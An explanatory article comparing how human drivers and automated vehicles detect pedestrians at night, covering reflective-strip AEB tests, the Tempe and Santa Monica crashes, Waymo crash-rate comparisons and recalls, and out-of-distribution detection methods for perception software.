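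Other experiments support the effect. In the 2005 study by Wood and colleagues, drivers facing no glare recognised every pedestrian who wore markings on their joints. *Seeing pedestrians at night* (Tyrrell, Wood and colleagues, 2009) tested 12 younger and 12 older drivers on a road with extra points of light, and found that this clutter did not hide the walking pattern.

### The same strips in front of automatic brakes

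Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested AEB with a similar arrangement of reflective strips. They drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 25 mph towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road. The mannequin wore black clothing, black trousers with a reflective jacket, black clothing with reflective strips on the joints and limbs, or white clothing. Light towers provided 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crosswalk. Federal guidance recommends 20 lux.

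The Honda hit the mannequin in 84% of the runs and the Mazda in 88%. The Subaru hit it only once, after slowing by more than 80%. The next table gives the average speed reductions on low beams from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), which has the full list.

| Car and road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Joint strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
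| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru, none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru, 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% for a mannequin in black, but it did not slow at all when the researchers added strips. The strips also made the Honda slow less at 10 and 20 lux. They could not do so on an unlit road, because the Honda did not slow there for black clothing even without them. High beams helped with black clothing, raising the speed reduction on an unlit road from 0% to 40% for the Honda and from 30% to 68% for the Mazda. The researchers did not test the strips with high beams.

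The strips reflect extra light towards the car, so a shortage of light can't explain these failures. IIHS does not know the cause. The strips may have overexposed parts of the image, or they may have divided the mannequin into separate bright bars that the software had not learned to recognise as a person. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be insufficient or the detection algorithms "too brittle" to handle variations in how pedestrians appear at night.

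Black and colleagues recorded how far away a driver recognised someone, whereas Kidd and Spivey recorded how much a car slowed, and AEB intervenes only shortly before a collision. Kidd and Spivey also used a mannequin, which doesn't move exactly like a person, and tested only three car models, none of them a robotaxi. Even so, two of the three cars did not brake for a mannequin wearing the kind of marking that helped drivers most, and IIHS points out that road workers and emergency crews wear similar garments.

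### What could a driver see in Tempe?

Herzberg appears in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, but the recording makes the road in Tempe look darker than it was. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably further than is visible in the recording.

Four days after the crash, at 10 p.m., the Tempe police tested how far away a driver could see someone there. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in a similar dark outfit, held a bicycle and stood at different points along Herzberg's likely path. Another officer drove the Uber car towards the site and reported seeing the stand-in from 637 feet (194 metres), when the stand-in was just off the median kerb.

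The driver was going 5 mph and knew what to look for. A driver who studies a vague shape for three seconds travels less than 7 metres at that speed, compared with 59 metres at the crash speed of about 44 mph. The test relied on one observer and did not reproduce the relative positions of the car and the pedestrian. The 637 feet is therefore the distance at which a prepared observer could see the pedestrian, and an unprepared driver at normal speed would probably have noticed her later.

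A much shorter distance would still have been enough, because the car needed only about 58 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared. When the car was 107 metres away, Herzberg was already in the road, with street lighting and nothing blocking the view. A driver watching the road would have had about 2.5 seconds to recognise her before the reaction time had to begin.

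This supports the NTSB's finding that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB was right not to claim certainty, because the young drivers on the Australian circuit recognised pedestrians in black at only 35 metres, though the circuit had no street lighting.

### Different triggers and different responses

An alert driver at night misses a pedestrian mainly because the eye receives too little light or contrast. Software can miss a clearly visible person who looks unlike its training examples. The two problems overlap, since cameras also need light, and a driver who doesn't expect anyone on a motorway makes a similar mistake to a network that relies on location. More light or reflective material usually helps a driver, but the Honda and Mazda results show that it can make software perform worse.

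People and software can also differ in how they respond to something they can't identify. A driver who sees a dark shape in the lane can brake without knowing whether it is a person, a deer or a roll of carpet. Uber's software treated an object labelled "other" as static and did not brake for Herzberg while it predicted that she would stay out of the lane. Not all systems follow such a rule, and some drivers don't slow down for a vague shape. Drivers also lose their advantage if they don't see the object at all, as usually happened in the worst condition Wood and colleagues tested.

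Software has a clear advantage in attention, because it doesn't drink, get tired or look at a phone. The NTSB found that the operator in Tempe spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same section of road about 23 minutes before the crash. Software can also lose track of a person, as Cruise's did after its robotaxi hit a pedestrian. But it does so because of particular inputs or rules, which engineers can study by replaying the recorded data.

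Only robotaxis have this advantage in full, because driver assistance still depends on a human's attention. The NTSB calls the Tempe operator's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

### When every car makes the same mistake

Human drivers differ in eyesight, age, sobriety and habits, so the next driver may see a pedestrian whom the last one missed. Self-driving cars with the same sensors and software share weaknesses, so one flaw can make them all fail in the same way, which is called a common-cause failure.

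Suppose 1,000 drivers pass a road worker at night, and each has a 10% chance of failing to recognise the worker. The expected number of failures is 100, whether or not the drivers' failures are related. The spread around that number depends on the correlation ρ between them:

variance = n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ],

where n is the number of drivers and p the chance that each one fails. If the failures are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 9.5, so the number of failures nearly always lies between 70 and 130. For 1,000 cars with one shared flaw, ρ can be as high as 1. The standard deviation is then 300, because there is a 90% chance that no car fails and a 10% chance that all of them do. The chance that two cars in a row miss the worker rises from 1% to 10%.

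Real cases fall between these extremes. Human failures are also correlated, because people have similar eyes and a black coat is hard for all of them to see. In the worst condition on the closed circuit, drivers missed 95% of the pedestrians. Identical cars approach a pedestrian at different distances and angles, so some may detect a pedestrian that others miss.

The results for reflective strips still look much like a common-cause failure, since neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed in any run with the strips. But the flaw did not affect the Subaru, and manufacturers use different hardware. Among the eight small SUVs in IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark*, some systems used one camera, and others used two cameras, a camera and radar, or radar alone. This variety limits how far a single flaw can spread, and there is less of it in a city where one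 company runs all the robotaxis.

Shared software also makes mistakes easier to correct. Each human driver has to learn the limits of their own night vision, and teaching them doesn't improve that vision. A company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every car that runs the software. But it first has to discover the flaw, and an update can't recover information that the sensors never captured. A faulty update can also spread a new error to all of those cars.

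### Do cameras suffice because humans drive with eyes?

Elon Musk defended Tesla's reliance on cameras in a post that Jalopnik quotes. He reasons that humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and "silicon neural nets" are the only way to a general solution. The argument assumes that people drive by vision and do it well enough, that cameras capture what eyes do, and that a network can interpret the images as well as a brain.

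The assumption that people drive by vision alone is close to true. They also hear sirens and feel the car move, but deaf people can drive.

Whether people see well enough to drive safely depends on the conditions. In one experiment on an unlit road, alert young drivers recognised a pedestrian in black too late to stop from 40 mph. A camera system that only matched their vision would hit the same pedestrian. Such a system could still be safer than human drivers overall, because it would avoid some crashes caused by drunkenness or distraction. But that advantage would not prevent this collision, since the drivers in the experiment were neither drunk nor distracted.

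Software could also slow down to 31 mph whenever it can see only 35 metres ahead, which people often fail to do because steering still feels easy. A car with only cameras could therefore be safe in the dark, though journeys would be slower. It would need to detect reliably when its cameras can't see well, and NHTSA's investigation has raised doubts about whether FSD can do that.

A car's cameras can cover every direction at once, but normal human vision resolves details about a sixtieth of a degree across, so matching it takes roughly 60 pixels per degree. The wide-angle simulated camera in the earlier examples has about 12.5 per degree at the centre of its image. With a lens that covers only 30 degrees, the same 2,048 pixels would provide about 68 per degree. Resolution is therefore a solvable problem, especially as the eye is this sharp only at the centre of gaze and loses much of that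 sharpness in dim light. However, a fixed camera can't avoid glare as a driver can by lowering the sun visor or moving their head.

The assumption about interpretation is the weakest. Humans can recognise a person from reflective strips, but a particular network may not have learned to. Two of the three cars in the IIHS study, the Honda and the Mazda, failed to brake for such strips. Both combine a camera with radar, while the third car, a Subaru, looks ahead with two cameras and no radar. These results show that cameras can work well at night, at least at 25 mph with a mannequin, and that adding radar doesn't guarantee good detection.

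Even if all four assumptions were true, they would show only that cameras can be enough, not that they are "the only way". Robotaxis already use lidar and radar as well as cameras. Jalopnik asks why a company would give up sensors that detect more than people can. Cost and the difficulty of combining sensors are reasonable answers, but neither follows from how humans drive.

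## How often do such failures cause crashes on public roads?

Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage data to compare its crash rate with human drivers'. The comparison covers crashes from all causes, so it includes the failures described so far but doesn't count them separately.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of injury crashes over that distance with the number it would expect from average human drivers in the same places. The table gives its results for some types of crash, regardless of who was at fault.

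| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Waymo had one pedestrian injury crash per 39 million miles, compared with one per 2.9 million for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on only seven crashes, so chance could have affected it. Assuming that human drivers would have had exactly 93 such crashes over the same distance, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 84% to 97%.

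Waymo estimated the 93 from police-reported crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then weighted the human crash rate towards the districts where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. Finally, it raised the number of injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. This last correction favours Waymo, but without it the expected number would still be about 63, and seven crashes would be 89% fewer.

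An earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, passed peer review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo, whose own researchers led the work, says it showed 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes. The company publishes the identifiers of the crash reports it uses, so outsiders can check its counts. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have other reservations, including that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

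### An independent count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint for IIHS, the insurers' institute whose tests of automatic brakes used reflective strips. The comparison covers July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver. The mileage comes from Waymo, but the researchers chose the crashes and built the benchmark.

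Companies with automated cars must report far smaller incidents to NHTSA than drivers report to the police. To make the reports comparable, the researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the incidents. This left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

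The study provides little evidence about pedestrians, because only one of the 64 crashes involved one. At the human rate there would have been about four. The resulting estimate is a 76% reduction, but the interval runs from a 97% reduction to a 69% increase. The absence of fatal crashes is also weak evidence. Human drivers would have had about 1.1 over the same distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have had none about a third of the time.

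Waymo's safety advantage depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues find 1.27 in their IIHS study. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area and Waymo's gives more weight to the busiest districts. Waymo's own vehicles have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in the city, which is 47% below the IIHS benchmark, compared with the 90% reduction that Waymo reports against its own.

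Both benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers, so they show how people actually drive, not how well a careful person could. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. This matters for injuries overall but hardly for pedestrians, who are outside the car.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers. This doesn't require mileage data, so every company can be included. A language model sorted the companies' crash descriptions into the categories that federal statisticians use for human crashes. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle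 ahead, while for human drivers the two are equally common.

A car that often overlooked what was in front of it would show the opposite pattern. There is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars rarely hit ordinary vehicles and fixed objects. The evidence is much weaker for unusual ones, which account for few crashes on either side of the comparison.

### Crashes in the dark

Neither Waymo nor IIHS gives separate crash rates for daylight and darkness. Waymo says it can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Teoh and colleagues report that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. They warn against reading this as a higher risk, because nobody has published how many miles each group drove in the dark.

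One can still work out what the missing mileage would have to be. If h is the share of human miles driven in the dark and w is Waymo's share, the ratio of Waymo's crash rate in the dark to the human rate is

0.32 × (0.41 / 0.27) × (h / w) ≈ 0.49 × (h / w).

If Waymo's cars and human drivers did the same share of their driving in the dark, Waymo's crash rate would be about half the human rate in the dark and about a quarter of it in daylight. If Waymo's share were twice the human share, which is plausible for a taxi service, its rate in the dark would also be about a quarter of the human rate. Waymo's cars would do worse than human drivers in the dark only if their share were less than half the human share.

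This is mildly reassuring about night driving in general, but it rests on 26 crashes, most of them with other vehicles, which have lights that pedestrians usually lack. A single pedestrian crash is too little evidence to judge how well the cars detect pedestrians at night.

### The dawn-and-dusk study of 2024

Many articles about self-driving cars and poor light cite *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), which compared 2,100 accidents involving automated vehicles with 35,113 involving human drivers. The study matched accidents that happened in similar conditions and estimated the odds that an automated vehicle was involved. Automated vehicles had lower odds of an accident than human drivers in most scenarios, but their odds were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as high when turning.

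The 2,100 accidents include crashes involving both automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems. The data run from 2016 to 2022 and come mainly from California, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024). They therefore include many early test cars that no longer represent the cars now on the road.

The samples are also small for any single condition. Dawn and dusk are short, so fewer accidents happen then, and matching divides those accidents into still smaller groups. If a matched group contained six of them, for example, random variation alone would make any expected number from about 2 to 13 plausible.

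Differences in mileage are the larger problem. Suppose a test fleet and human drivers are equally safe per mile, both at dusk and at other times, but the fleet does 12% of its driving at dusk and human drivers do 5%. The odds that an accident happened at dusk would still be about 2.6 times as high for the fleet as for human drivers. Abdel-Aty and Ding describe accident frequency per distance travelled as crucial to their study.

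Later research hasn't settled the matter. Teoh and colleagues count dawn and dusk as daylight, so their figures can't confirm or refute the result for dawn and dusk. Jang found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, which seems to contradict the finding on turning. But Jang warns that the two studies measure different things, one the odds within matched conditions and the other the mix of crashes. A weakness at dawn and dusk is plausible because low sun can blind a camera, especially for driver-assistance systems without lidar, but the figure of 5.25 shouldn't be applied to a current robotaxi.

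### Recalls over unusual objects and scenes

Rare failures are easier to find in recall filings than in crash rates, because companies file recalls even when the failures have caused few or no crashes. The table lists the recalls that concern unusual objects and scenes, including two by Zoox from the first section.

| Company and year | Object or scene | Stage that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2024 | Pickup towed backwards | Path prediction |
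| Waymo, 2024 | Utility pole | Judging the damage a detected object could do, plus a gap in the map |
| Waymo, 2025 | Chains and gates | Not stated |
| Zoox, 2025 | Pedestrian right beside a stationary car | Tracking |
| Waymo, 2025 | School bus with flashing lights | Planning |
| Waymo, 2026 | Flooded lane | Planning |
| Waymo, 2026 | Freeway construction zone | Recognising the zone, planning, or both |
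| Zoox, 2026 | Heavy smoke | Detection or planning |
| Waymo, 2026 | Closed freeway lane | Not established |

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden pole in a Phoenix alley at low speed while pulling over. The filing that NHTSA published lists both the software and the map as components of the defect, and Waymo updated both within about two weeks.

Collisions with chains and gates are harder to explain. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* describes collisions with "chains, gates, and other gate-like roadway barriers", none of which injured anyone. A chain is thin enough to return few lidar pulses, so the software may have failed to detect it. That explanation is less likely for a solid gate, which the software may instead have detected and judged passable. The form's cause field contains only the letters "NR", as it does for the pole and the towed pickup.

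The school-bus recall is clearer. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop for a bus with flashing red lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. The software had evidently detected something that required it to stop. Waymo had also designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses, according to the filing, which suggests that a sensible rule for one situation produced the wrong action in another.

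In the flooding case, an unoccupied car came to an impassable stretch of water on a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, slowed without stopping, and drove in. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* gives the recall as 3,791 vehicles with an estimated defect rate of 100%. Every car had the software that would have done the same, so the size of a recall indicates the size of the fleet rather than the number of failures. Waymo's recall over the towed pickup covered only 444 vehicles, as InsideEVs reports, because the fleet was much smaller in early 2024.

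### Closed lanes, twice in one year

The construction-zone recall of June 2026 followed 13 incidents. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones of a lane closure on 18 May, according to The Washington Times (2026). One would expect a common-cause failure to make several cars repeat the same mistake on one day.

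According to the notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the April events happened because the cars did not recognise what they were driving past. Waymo's other explanation, that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, may therefore apply mainly to the cones in May, though the company doesn't assign causes to individual events. Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix.

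In November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that, according to the department, three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to pass a Highway Patrol car that was slowing traffic. Days later, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic.

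*Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports 11 cases in which Waymo robotaxis entered closed lanes. Waymo said that none led to a collision or injury and that it was still developing a remedy. This was the second recall for similar scenes within five months, which suggests that Waymo's changes after the first did not cover enough of the ways a road crew can close a lane.

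None of Waymo's recalls in the table is for failing to detect a pedestrian, which is consistent with its low rate of pedestrian crashes. But road workers stand in closed lanes, so a car that enters one could endanger them.

### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a Santa Monica school. Waymo says its software detected her at once and the car slowed from 17 mph to under 6, and investigators have published nothing that contradicts this. The case was still open when Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* covered the construction-zone recall that summer.

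Waymo also claims that an attentive human driver would have hit her at a significantly higher speed. This is plausible if the driver was also going 17 mph. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 0.7 seconds of hard braking, and a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would probably not have started braking before hitting her.

But the starting speed matters more than it might seem. Braking over a fixed distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed. The distance that slowed the car from 17 to 6 mph would have completely stopped a car that was doing

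√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph.

By Waymo's own figures, driving about 1 mph slower might have prevented the contact. An attentive driver outside a school might well have driven that slowly, so a comparison that assumes a human driver would also be going 17 mph leaves out the most important decision, which is how fast to drive.

### The man on Interstate 80

At about 2:35 a.m. on 22 October 2026, a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old man who was crossing Interstate 80 on foot in Vallejo, California. The 26-year-old driver told the California Highway Patrol that Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, was on.

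The Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026) gives the Highway Patrol's preliminary account of the car's video. The Tesla was going about 70 mph when a man walked from the right shoulder into its path. The video shows the car braking and veering left before its right front corner hit him. At least one other vehicle then appears to have hit him while he lay in the road, which CBS News' *Pedestrian killed in overnight crash on I-80 in Vallejo* also reports.

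The car braked and swerved before the impact, so either the driver or the software must have detected the man. The Highway Patrol hasn't said which. The software may have missed him completely if it was the driver who reacted. If the software reacted, either it detected him too late or nobody could have stopped in time.

The Tesla was in the second lane from the left, according to CBS News. If the freeway has four lanes there, the man crossed two of them first, which takes roughly five seconds at an ordinary walking pace. At 70 mph, a car covers about 160 metres in that time and needs about 70 metres to stop. A system that recognised him as soon as he entered the road could have stopped the car, but the darkness and the unusual place for a pedestrian could both have delayed recognition. The car also veered in the direction he was walking, as Uber's software had planned to do in Tempe.

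All of this depends on the driver's statement. A driver who has just killed someone has a reason to say the car was in control, but may be right. The same uncertainty applies to a crash nine days earlier in Fairfield, on the same interstate. A Tesla drove through a closure marked with cones and flares and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, and that investigators had not independently confirmed this. The cars' data logs could show whether the software was driving in each crash. Neither crash should be counted as a robotaxi failure.

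### What crash reports leave out

A company that reports a crash to NHTSA gives the speed, road, damage and injuries, along with a short description. It doesn't have to state what the software detected, how the software classified the object or where it predicted the object would go. The public has this information about the Tempe and Cruise crashes only because detailed investigations of both were released.

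The descriptions often lack detail. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all of them, and some companies had blacked out the whole text. Jang compared the descriptions with the fixed fields on the same forms. In 46% of the crashes where a field listed a police agency, the language model classified the crash as too minor to report because the description didn't mention the police.

The wording of the descriptions can also mislead. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had run into the other party, but the model identified only seven of these from the descriptions. Companies write these texts, and it is natural for them to describe what the other road user did. The texts seldom show whether a pedestrian was hard to recognise.

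Crash data leave out near misses. If a car overlooks 100 pedestrians in its path, and 98 of them avoid being hit because they step aside or a backup system reacts late, the data contain only two events. The company may not know about the other 98 either. Engineers can search their recordings for hard braking or for objects that were detected late, but if the software never registered a person, nothing in its output flags the moment for review.

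Failures such as driving into closed lanes can stay out of the crash statistics. According to the two recalls, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway areas at least 24 times in 2026. These entries did not affect the company's comparison with human drivers, which excludes freeways and counts only crashes. NHTSA has also raised its reporting threshold, so since June 2025 companies have not had to report many of the minor contacts they once did. This makes the data easier to compare with police reports but removes some early signs of weakness.

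### Safer on average, worse in one kind of scene

A large average improvement can hide a scene in which the software is worse than a human driver. Waymo's pedestrian figures are consistent with this. Suppose one of the 93 injury crashes expected from human drivers would involve a pedestrian in an unusual situation, such as lying in the road. The split of Waymo's seven crashes below is invented, but the totals are real.

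| Scene | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92 | 4 | −96% |
| Unusual | 1 | 3 | +200% |
| All | 93 | 7 | −93% |

In this example, the robotaxi is three times as dangerous as a human driver in the unusual scene but still prevents 86 injury crashes overall. A city that replaced its human drivers with such cars would have far fewer injured pedestrians, although a person lying in the road would be in more danger.

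Knowing how the seven crashes divided would not be enough to confirm the weakness. If the expected number is one, three or more crashes will happen by chance about 8% of the time. With four times the mileage, over a billion miles, the same rates would give 12 crashes where human drivers would have four, and a gap that large would happen by chance less than 0.1% of the time. A scene ten times as rare would require ten times as many miles for the same certainty, and Waymo would have changed the software many times by then.

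## Can the software tell that it is looking at something unfamiliar?

A weakness in one rare kind of scene can take a billion miles to show up in crash statistics. It would matter less if the software could detect that something is unfamiliar and that its labels may be wrong, because the car could then slow down or keep its distance. Researchers call this ability out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. When the software marks the individual pixels or lidar points that belong to no known category, they call it anomaly segmentation.

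*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of unfamiliar input: new categories of object, changes in light or weather, and objects of a known category with features the network hasn't seen, such as a car with a large bullbar. Most anomaly segmentation for roads deals with new categories, but a person lying in the road belongs to a known category, and only the posture is new.

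### How a wrong label gets 98% confidence

For each category, a classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax formula then converts the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K)),

where zₖ is the logit for category k and K is the number of categories. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, each one depends on how a category compares with the others on the list, and not on how well it fits the object.

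Suppose a network knows only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. A real car gives logits of 12, 4 and 3, so the probability of "vehicle" is 0.9995. A mattress lying in the road gives 3, −1 and −2. These are all far below 12, so nothing on the list fits well. But "vehicle" still leads by 4, and its probability is

e³ / (e³ + e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = 20.09 / 20.59 ≈ 0.98.

A catch-all category helps only with objects that resemble its training examples. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) tested a network with an extra "void" category on images of lost cargo and other obstacles. The network caught 95% of the obstacle pixels only when it also flagged 99.99% of the ordinary ones.

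A network's confidence can even grow as an object gets less familiar, so high confidence doesn't show that the object is familiar. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that, for a common type of network, moving an input ever further from the training data almost always pushes the softmax confidence towards 1. Pixel values have limits, so real images can't move infinitely far, and the proof doesn't mean that every strange object gets a confident label.

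*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) shows the effect in a small experiment. In it, a classifier learned to separate numbers drawn from two overlapping bell curves, centred on −0.4 and 0.4. The classifier was least certain near 0, where it had the most training examples, and became confident around −6 and 6, where it had almost none. That confidence is correct if every number comes from one of the two curves, because at 6 one curve is about 120 times as high as the other. It is an error only if the number comes from somewhere else, and a closed-set classifier cannot represent that possibility.

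### Five ways to score unfamiliarity

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability the network gives to any category for a pixel. A lower score marks the pixel as more unfamiliar. This assumes that the network splits its probability between several categories when it meets an unfamiliar object. The assumption fails for the mattress, whose score of 0.98 is barely below the 0.9995 of a real car. The score also flags pixels on the border between two ordinary objects, where the probability is split even though neither object is unfamiliar.

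The energy score uses the size of the logits, which softmax discards:

E = −log(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K)).

The car has an energy of −12 and the mattress −3, so the two are now easy to tell apart. The method assumes that unfamiliar objects produce low logits, but ordinary training doesn't enforce this. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 but doesn't change the softmax probabilities or the training penalty calculated from them. In the obstacle tests by Rai and colleagues, catching 95% of the obstacle pixels with the energy score meant also flagging 79% of ordinary pixels, compared with 56% for maximum softmax and 36% for the largest logit alone.

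A third approach measures distance in feature space. Before it computes logits, the network turns each pixel into a long list of numbers, its features. Engineers record the average and spread of these features for each known category. With a single feature, the distance of a new pixel with value x from a category with average μ and spread σ is |x − μ| / σ, and the Mahalanobis distance extends this to many features. This assumes that each category forms one compact cloud and that unfamiliar objects fall outside all of them. But as Hölle and colleagues point out, a "car" pixel may show a windscreen, a door or a tyre. A cloud wide enough to contain all of these can also include unfamiliar objects. Comparing each pixel with its nearest training examples doesn't require a single cloud, but it still fails if the features don't capture what makes the object unusual.

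Engineers can also show the network examples of strangeness. In outlier exposure, they cut objects such as animals or furniture out of other photographs, paste them into street scenes and train the network to separate them from everything else. The ideal score would be the likelihood ratio

p_out(x) / p_in(x),

which says how much more probable the features x are for an unfamiliar object than for a familiar one. Nobody knows p_out, because it would have to cover everything missing from the training data, so the pasted objects stand in for it. The network may learn to recognise those particular objects, or the unnatural edges around them. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, note that performance drops when the training outliers don't resemble the real ones.

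Hölle and colleagues try to limit this problem by having the network output amounts of evidence. If e₁ is the evidence that a pixel is unfamiliar and e₀ the evidence that it is familiar, the probability that it is unfamiliar is

(e₁ + 1) / (e₁ + e₀ + 2),

and the uncertainty is 2 / (e₁ + e₀ + 2). With no evidence either way, the probability is 0.5 and the uncertainty 1. With 49 units on each side, the probability is again 0.5, but the uncertainty is only 0.02. Training penalises misleading evidence, which makes the network more cautious where it has few examples. On real obstacles such as boxes and pallets, this cut the false-positive rate from 6.63% to 1.20%, compared with the same network after standard training.

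The last group of methods looks for regions that don't fit any known category well. Some networks divide an image into about a hundred candidate regions and give each a category and a confidence. If a region covers a pixel with a strength of 0.95 and the network is 90% confident that the region is a car, the pixel's score for "car" is 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.86. The anomaly score is 1 minus the pixel's highest category score, so it is about 0.14 for this pixel and 0.85 for a pixel whose highest score is 0.15. This works well for large objects, because the network makes one decision for the whole object. It fails when the network assigns the object to a known category by mistake, for example when the "road" region also covers a small box. Hölle and colleagues add that these methods can also mislabel an entire region.

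### What the benchmarks report

Researchers mostly compare these methods with two measures. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the method flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a pixel raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) averages precision over all levels of recall. Suppose a method ranks five pixels from most to least strange, and only the first and third are anomalous. Precision is 1 at the first pixel and 2/3 at the third, so the AP is the average of those two values, 0.83, or 83 on the usual 100-point scale.

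FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones, so a lower score is better.

The table gives the highest AP for each camera benchmark in the comparison by Hölle and colleagues. That comparison leaves out Fishyscapes Lost and Found, so the result for it comes from *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026). SegmentMeIfYouCan has one track for animals and unusual vehicles and another for small obstacles. Fishyscapes has a "Static" part, with objects pasted into street scenes, and a part with real obstacles from the Lost and Found collection.

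| Benchmark | Method | Trained with outliers | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | UNO | Yes | 96.33 | 1.98% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | RbA | Yes | 95.12 | 0.08% |
| Lost and Found | NFlowJS | Yes | 89.28 | 0.65% |
| Fishyscapes Static | UNO | Yes | 98.00 | 0.04% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Yan and Elger | No | 75.01 | 11.20% |
| RoadAnomaly | PixOOD | No | 96.39 | 4.30% |

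Software has become better at detecting unfamiliar objects. On RoadAnomaly, maximum softmax has an average precision of 20.59 and a false positive rate of 68.44% at a 95% true positive rate. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, its average precision is only 6.02.

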